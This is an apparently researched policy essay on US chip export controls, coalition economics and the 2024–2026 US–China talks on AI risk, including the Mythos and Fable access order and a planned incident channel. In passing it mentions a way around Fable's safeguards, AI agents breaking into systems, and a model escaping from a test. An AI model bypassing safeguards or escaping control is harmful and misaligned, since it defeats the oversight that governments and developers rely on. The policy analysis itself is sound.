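HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. He thought Singapore could manage the loss of this trade and was more worried about chips for local companies and data centres.

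Malaysia has more at stake in the data centres themselves, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in them since 2021. Demand from Chinese companies for rented chips helped to drive this investment, so the remote-access rule threatens the data centres' customer base as well as their chip supply. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive, and some Malaysian deals were on hold even before the rule came out.

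An operator may be unable to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. According to Okun and Viterale, China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei chips could be breaking Chinese law. If Beijing treated the remote-access rule the same way, a Malaysian company could face penalties from China for turning away a Chinese tenant and from the United States for keeping it.

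The Gulf states have money and energy, and they have largely chosen working with American partners over hosting Chinese companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion on similar terms.

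### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small

Countries that stay out of a safety agreement still benefit if it prevents a disaster. Environmental treaties have the same problem, and Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models how many countries would join one voluntarily. In his model, identical countries choose whether to cooperate. If z of them do, each country gets:

cooperating: −c + dz
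not cooperating: bz

Here c is what a country gives up by cooperating, d is what a cooperating country gains from each country that cooperates, and b is what a non-cooperating country gains from each. The coalition's members act together and keep cooperating only if it benefits them as a group, but each is free to leave.

Suppose there are ten countries, a safety commitment costs 10, and each commitment is worth 4 to every country, whether or not that country has committed. If three countries commit, each gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth country would get 6 by joining but already gets 12 from outside, so it doesn't join. The ten countries together gain 90, compared with 300 if all ten committed.

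If each commitment is instead worth only 1.05 to each country, nine members would lose by cooperating, so the agreement needs all ten, and any country that leaves ends it. Everyone joins, but the total gain is only 5. With these payoffs, the number that joins is the cost of a commitment divided by its value to each country (c/d), rounded up to a whole number. The more valuable cooperation is relative to its cost, the smaller the group that can gain from it, and the more countries can leave the work to that group.

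Barrett also argues that getting members to comply is easier than keeping them in the agreement. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave like an outsider, so a penalty that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. That holds only if the other members can detect the cheating, and they may not detect a secret training run.

The result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because far fewer countries can build the most dangerous systems. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power for leading models. Treaties among a few countries can work well, and FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as an example. Economists also disagree about how general the result is. Karp and Simon (2012) show that it depends on the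 payoffs assumed in earlier models, and that large coalitions are possible even when the gains are large.

### Chips as a penalty for staying out

To give countries a reason to join a climate agreement, Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He finds that without such a penalty, climate coalitions either have few members or make only small emissions cuts. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would produce high participation for carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. Barrett points to a real case, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it and which almost every country has joined.

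Access to chips could serve the same purpose as the tariff, as it would in the certification schemes. In the example where a commitment is worth 4, suppose access is worth 8 to each of the ten countries. The table shows what the last country gets if the other nine have joined.

| Who can buy chips | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 + 8 = 38 | 36 + 8 = 44 |
| Members only | 38 | 36 |
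| Members, but a second supplier offers chips worth 5 to anyone | 38 | 36 + 5 = 41 |

A country that joins loses 10 and gets back 4, so the penalty for losing access to chips has to exceed 6. When only members can buy chips, the penalty is 8 and all ten countries join. The second supplier cuts the penalty to 3, and countries then leave one after another until three remain, as in the case without a penalty. The second supplier's chips can be worse than the club's and still have this effect, as long as they are worth more than 2, which brings the penalty below 6.

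The second supplier's output also limits how many countries would leave. If it could supply only three countries, three would leave and the other seven would stay, because they would have nowhere else to buy. Huawei makes so few chips that it could draw away at most a few buyers over the next few years. The effect would be larger if China concentrated its exports on countries where big data centres were about to be built, but Chinese developers want those chips themselves.

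A club also needs China, the main alternative supplier, as a member. Outsiders would then have almost nowhere else to buy chips, and the United States and China could ask a great deal of third countries. If only the United States and its allies belonged, each demand they made would give China a chance to sell chips without conditions.

Nordhaus adds that members must be able to penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. Withholding chips meets this condition while chips are scarce, but it would cost members more in a glut.

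Members must also believe that joining protects them from being cut off. If a member expects the supplier to cut it off anyway with probability q, access is worth only 8 × (1 − q). Joining is then worthwhile only if q is below 25 per cent, even without a second supplier.

### What American measures ask of other countries

The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers depended mostly on alliances. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that they also divided the European Union, with most western members in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. A second-tier government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security. This resembled a club, but governments gained better access by making security commitments, not by agreeing to test AI models. Because the rule never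 took full effect, nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

When American officials decide on the licences now required for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, they will also consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with American enforcement, according to National Law Review. Malaysia's trade minister quickly told data-centre operators to comply. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong offered within a day to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. Singapore had already allowed an inspection in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a local data-centre company that American authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

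A penalty can change what a government does, at least when that government has few other sellers to turn to, but so far penalties have brought help with export enforcement and no safety commitments. A telecommunications company or national AI project in Singapore needs a licence to own advanced chips. The exemption for American companies also lets it avoid the wait by renting from an American cloud provider.

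On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls beyond chips by requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

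The order may have been a kind of safety measure. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to AI Frontiers, the government may have wanted to block Fable for Americans as well and used export controls because they were available.

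Whatever the motive, the order worked badly as a club penalty. It had no published criteria and at first no exemption for allies, so foreign governments could not have kept their access by behaving well. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a small group of approved users regained access to Mythos on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with stronger safeguards.

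### Allied responses and national supply

Allied governments first tried to regain access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that on 17 June President Macron led talks with other G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the best models through trusted partners. If such a scheme set standards for how partners protect and test the models, it could become a small safety club. In public, though, European politicians talked mostly about independence. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who warned that a foreign government could cut their countries off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Singapore and Britain.

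The harm was probably small. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and that few European public services depended on the two models. But even a brief cut-off can lead to large investments. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

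The European effort began before the shutdown. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a package that aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years and attract about €422 billion of investment over a decade. Nolan notes that the Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from, and that only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. A separate programme would build four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. Europe would have to import the chips, and the sites together would have fewer than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2.

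Most national programmes have the same weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. They conclude that countries without a leading developer can't realistically train the best models, but many could run existing ones in their own data centres for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Running its own copy of a model would protect a country against an order like the one in June, since nobody could switch that copy off, but it wouldn't protect the country's supply of new chips.

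The models that a country can run this way are increasingly Chinese. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

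They blame American restrictions for pushing customers towards China, and cite the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can at most have affected the timing and marketing of the release. Chinese models' rise on OpenRouter also began before June, and low prices explain much of it. A government can also use Chinese models while staying aligned with the United States. The Emirates, for example, run Qwen-based models and have accepted American terms for their chips.

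Still, a cut-off gives other governments a reason to prefer models that no provider can withdraw, and these are harder to include in a safety agreement. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future models, and Washington has considered restricting the use of Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent countries to keep their own copies of the weights. A country that did so would keep its access whatever Washington and Beijing did, but the two governments could no longer withdraw a model by bilateral agreement if it later proved dangerous.

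## How chip controls have entered the US–China talks on AI risk

Chinese officials raised chip controls at the first US–China meeting on AI risk, in 2024. According to public accounts of the 2026 meetings, the two governments have mostly discussed chip controls and AI risk separately. They have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions, while the United States has loosened its chip controls and then tightened them again.

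### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi approved talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

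This account comes largely from the American side, but the Chinese foreign ministry also said after the meeting that China had objected to US restrictions on its AI industry. The White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates for the talks' failure to stay on AI risk. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Chhabra later defended the chip controls before the Senate on Anthropic's behalf. Better-matched delegations might have kept the discussion on AI risk, but Beijing may have sent diplomats because it wanted to discuss the controls.

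Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at any intellectual task, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. The chip controls, by contrast, already affected Chinese companies.

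In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack if a person decided whether to launch, so the statement was narrower than the accord the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement was also non-binding, and each country was publicly affirming what it already wanted to do. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's policy depended on the other's.

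In China's account of the Lima meeting, Xi also criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for its technology controls. Within three weeks, Washington tightened the chip controls and Beijing banned mineral exports to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, but it required so little that withdrawing it would have achieved nothing.

### The dialogue agreed in Beijing

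Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it didn't seem particularly interested. That changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

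After the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. A protocol suggests common rules, which a dialogue may never produce. Neither man described a signed safety pact.

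China had trouble getting access to advanced American AI models as well as chips. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They would leave model access out of the talks, because offering Chinese institutions the best American models has become politically toxic in Washington. Chinese experts therefore couldn't directly examine the danger that Beijing was being invited to discuss.

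The American government was also still competing. In June, Bessent named a Chinese lead in AI as the main danger (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### What Washington added in September

By September, economic officials were handling the AI proposals alongside trade. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington later that week.

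At the summit, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said both presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". It named the new talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference matters little in practice but shows the governments did not issue one agreed text.

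The presidents also differed on restraint, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So in public, the leader of the country under chip controls asked for more safety measures than the leader of the country imposing them. However, general safeguards might burden China less than a specific limit would, and calling for them also puts pressure on the country that is ahead.

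The same week, the two sides extended their tariff truce, which was due to expire in November, by two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists technology restrictions among the questions that the extension pushed into the next round of trade negotiations, along with tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths. If the governments bargain over chips, they may therefore do so in the trade talks, where Washington wants minerals and soybean sales, rather than in the talks on AI risk.

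### How an incident channel might work

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also set up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development.

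EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested how to fill some of these gaps. Paul Triolo, the consultant who criticised Anthropic's approach to China, thinks that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and would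 have both leaders told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

The channel's usefulness would depend on the threshold for sending a warning. If a warning is required only after serious harm, the other country may learn of the problem too late to protect its own systems. If every unauthorised access by an AI agent requires a warning, companies could have to report many minor events, and a rival would learn something about their models from each report.

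Chip controls give a Chinese company an extra reason not to report an AI incident. If a model escaped from a test on smuggled chips, a full report could expose the supplier. The governments could avoid this by leaving hardware out of the first warning. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

A communication channel does not guarantee that the other side will answer. China cut several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls about an AI incident could also go unanswered during a dispute over chips, unless technical staff on both sides had authority to keep talking.

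### A new chip rule on the eve of Shenzhen

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US government announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead.

The timing was also awkward for the White House. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. On the day of the announcement, Trump told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested to Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would ease the controls simply because time had passed, without any safety commitment in return.

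Bessent, the main public voice on the AI dialogue, was also pressing for stricter chip controls. He had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, his own department helped draft the new rule. Chinese officials would therefore hear about shared risks and tighter chip supply from the same person, even if American officials separated the two subjects on the agenda.

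According to Head Topics, Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and they do not appear in China's account of the meeting. They may have come up in private. Xi's published remark that the two countries should manage unresolved differences and prevent escalation could refer to the chip dispute or to several others.

The clearest new claim about AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets his words beside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency:

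| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Bessent, on television | Xinhua, reporting Xi's words to Trump |
| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Human role | People always involved, with no autonomous "major military actions" | AI "remains under human control" |
| Form | Something both presidents agreed | Something the two countries should work on together |

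These accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a military commitment. Even that account is ambiguous, because Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, a drone could select its own targets once a person had approved the mission.

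*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. If the presidents meant what Bessent described, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it would be much harder to inspect than a count of chips, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved in the decision.

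### The truce that surrounds the talks

The tariff truce now runs until 10 January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the truce's future will probably depend on Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two presidents also have to complete a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods.

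Progress since Shenzhen has been in farm trade. An agricultural working group first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, but Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports no specific agreements and no date for another meeting. Washington has meanwhile threatened new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China and other economies. UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reports that Guo opposed tariff wars and called for consultations.

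Two deadlines and a change of Congress fall in January and February. China's suspension of its mineral ban was due to end in late November, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended it until 27 January, according to VOA. Foreign data centres have until mid-February to get licences for their existing Chinese tenants. The new US Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that the Democrats, who won the midterm elections, had signalled they would press for stricter controls on high-end chips. If the truce collapsed, the incident channel could stall even if neither government cancelled it, because the officials who are supposed to set it up would be busy with retaliation.

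### Why Beijing sees containment

Xi has called for human control over AI, and China already tests and regulates its public AI services. But China objects that the United States decides which Chinese advances count as dangerous while trying to stay ahead itself. Bessent gave that objection some support after Shenzhen, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

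Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year. But he told NDTV that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and warned against "excessive illusions". On this view, a Chinese negotiator has little reason to accept limits in the hope that Washington will later relax its chip controls, because the controls follow from that choice.

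The controls may also have changed what Chinese leaders want. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, argues that the controls strengthened Beijing's belief that it must not depend on another power in any critical sector. Although China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the controls, Andrade's argument about bargaining is plausible. Economic pressure works better when the target can accept what is demanded, and a government that sees permanent American dominance as the alternative will endure a great deal to avoid it. Asking China to warn others about an escaped model is therefore a much smaller request than asking it to limit training while America keeps its lead.

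China is also considering controls of its own. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list. The ministries said they wanted to stop AI technology from escaping control or spreading improperly, while still allowing normal exchanges. The proposal weakens any Chinese claim that technology controls are illegitimate in themselves. It would also subject the US to such controls, and American officials might well suspect a commercial motive behind the safety language.

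### Why Washington keeps chips separate

American supporters of the talks have practical reasons for leaving chips out. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to share tests and safeguards regularly, without making one side's safety work conditional on what the other does. Members of Congress who want tighter controls could then support the exchange without appearing to trade away American security. MacCarthy and Schonander would also forbid American negotiators from using safety talks to weaken Chinese AI, such as by pressing China to abandon open models.

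This approach suits measures that each country would want anyway. If a test finds a dangerous flaw, a developer benefits from knowing about it whether or not its rival runs the same test. The approach is much less useful for a burdensome limit, such as a pause, which a country might accept only if its rival did too. MacCarthy and Schonander don't claim that it suits such limits, since they think the talks shouldn't aim for a binding treaty.

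Another American reason is fear of a bad bargain. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, wants negotiators to stay focused on American interests. The Los Angeles Times compares the situation to China's entry into the World Trade Organization and to cybersecurity negotiations under Obama. Many in Washington now believe that in both cases China presented itself as the weaker side and won terms that hurt American companies. A bad bargain over chips would also be harder to undo than one over tariffs.

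Bessent also argues that the offer may be worth little. He told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. Beijing might no longer want American chips, but it could also want better ones or distrust the supply. Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute abroad, which suggests that demand for American technology remains strong.

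### What the meetings can tell us

The two governments made all of these commitments while chip controls were in force, which is good evidence that controls do not rule out all cooperation on AI risk. The Shenzhen meeting is the strongest case, because Beijing had an obvious excuse to cancel. It has suspended talks over other disputes, including nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But China also had a tariff truce to protect in November 2026, so it may have gone ahead with the meeting to preserve the truce rather than because it valued talking about AI.

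Neither side has agreed to limit the size of a training run, delay a model or admit inspectors. The commitments so far need much less trust or verification than a pause would. Neither government has much temptation to break a promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because neither wants a machine to make that decision. These meetings therefore don't show whether a commitment that either side would be tempted to break could survive chip controls. According to VOA, Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He spoke before Shenzhen, which added a broader principle but no published obligation.

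Some supporters of the controls might see the 2026 talks as proof that pressure works. The order of events doesn't settle this:

| Meeting | Result on AI risk | American chip policy at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | Controls of 2022 and 2023 in force |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on nuclear decisions | Tightened in the following weeks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Decision to hold a dialogue | Loosened for the H200 in January, with few exports |
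| Washington, September 2026 | Plan for an incident channel | H200 sales allowed, Blackwell sales barred |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Differing accounts of human control | Tightened the same week |

The United States and China have reached agreements both after controls were loosened and after they were tightened. Controls were already in place before Biden and Xi approved the first talks, so there is no earlier period of talks without controls for comparison. The largest change before the Beijing meeting was in Washington, where an administration that had shown little interest in talks became alarmed by Mythos. If Sullivan's account is right, part of the question is why the United States returned to talks.

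Chinese interest could have grown for the same reason. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of top Chinese laboratories had complained about a shortage of compute before it appeared. The controls contributed to that shortage, so they may have made the American lead more frightening and talks more attractive. But a powerful American model could have worried Beijing even if Chinese companies had plenty of chips, and China also wanted stable trade and successful summits.

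It is equally possible that the controls held the talks back. Without them, the Geneva delegations might have spent their time on AI risk, and the dialogue of 2026 might have started two years earlier. Records of what Chinese leaders discussed before each meeting would help to tell these explanations apart. So would a change in chip policy that didn't coincide with a new model, a summit or a tariff deadline, but there has hardly been a time without one of these since the talks began.
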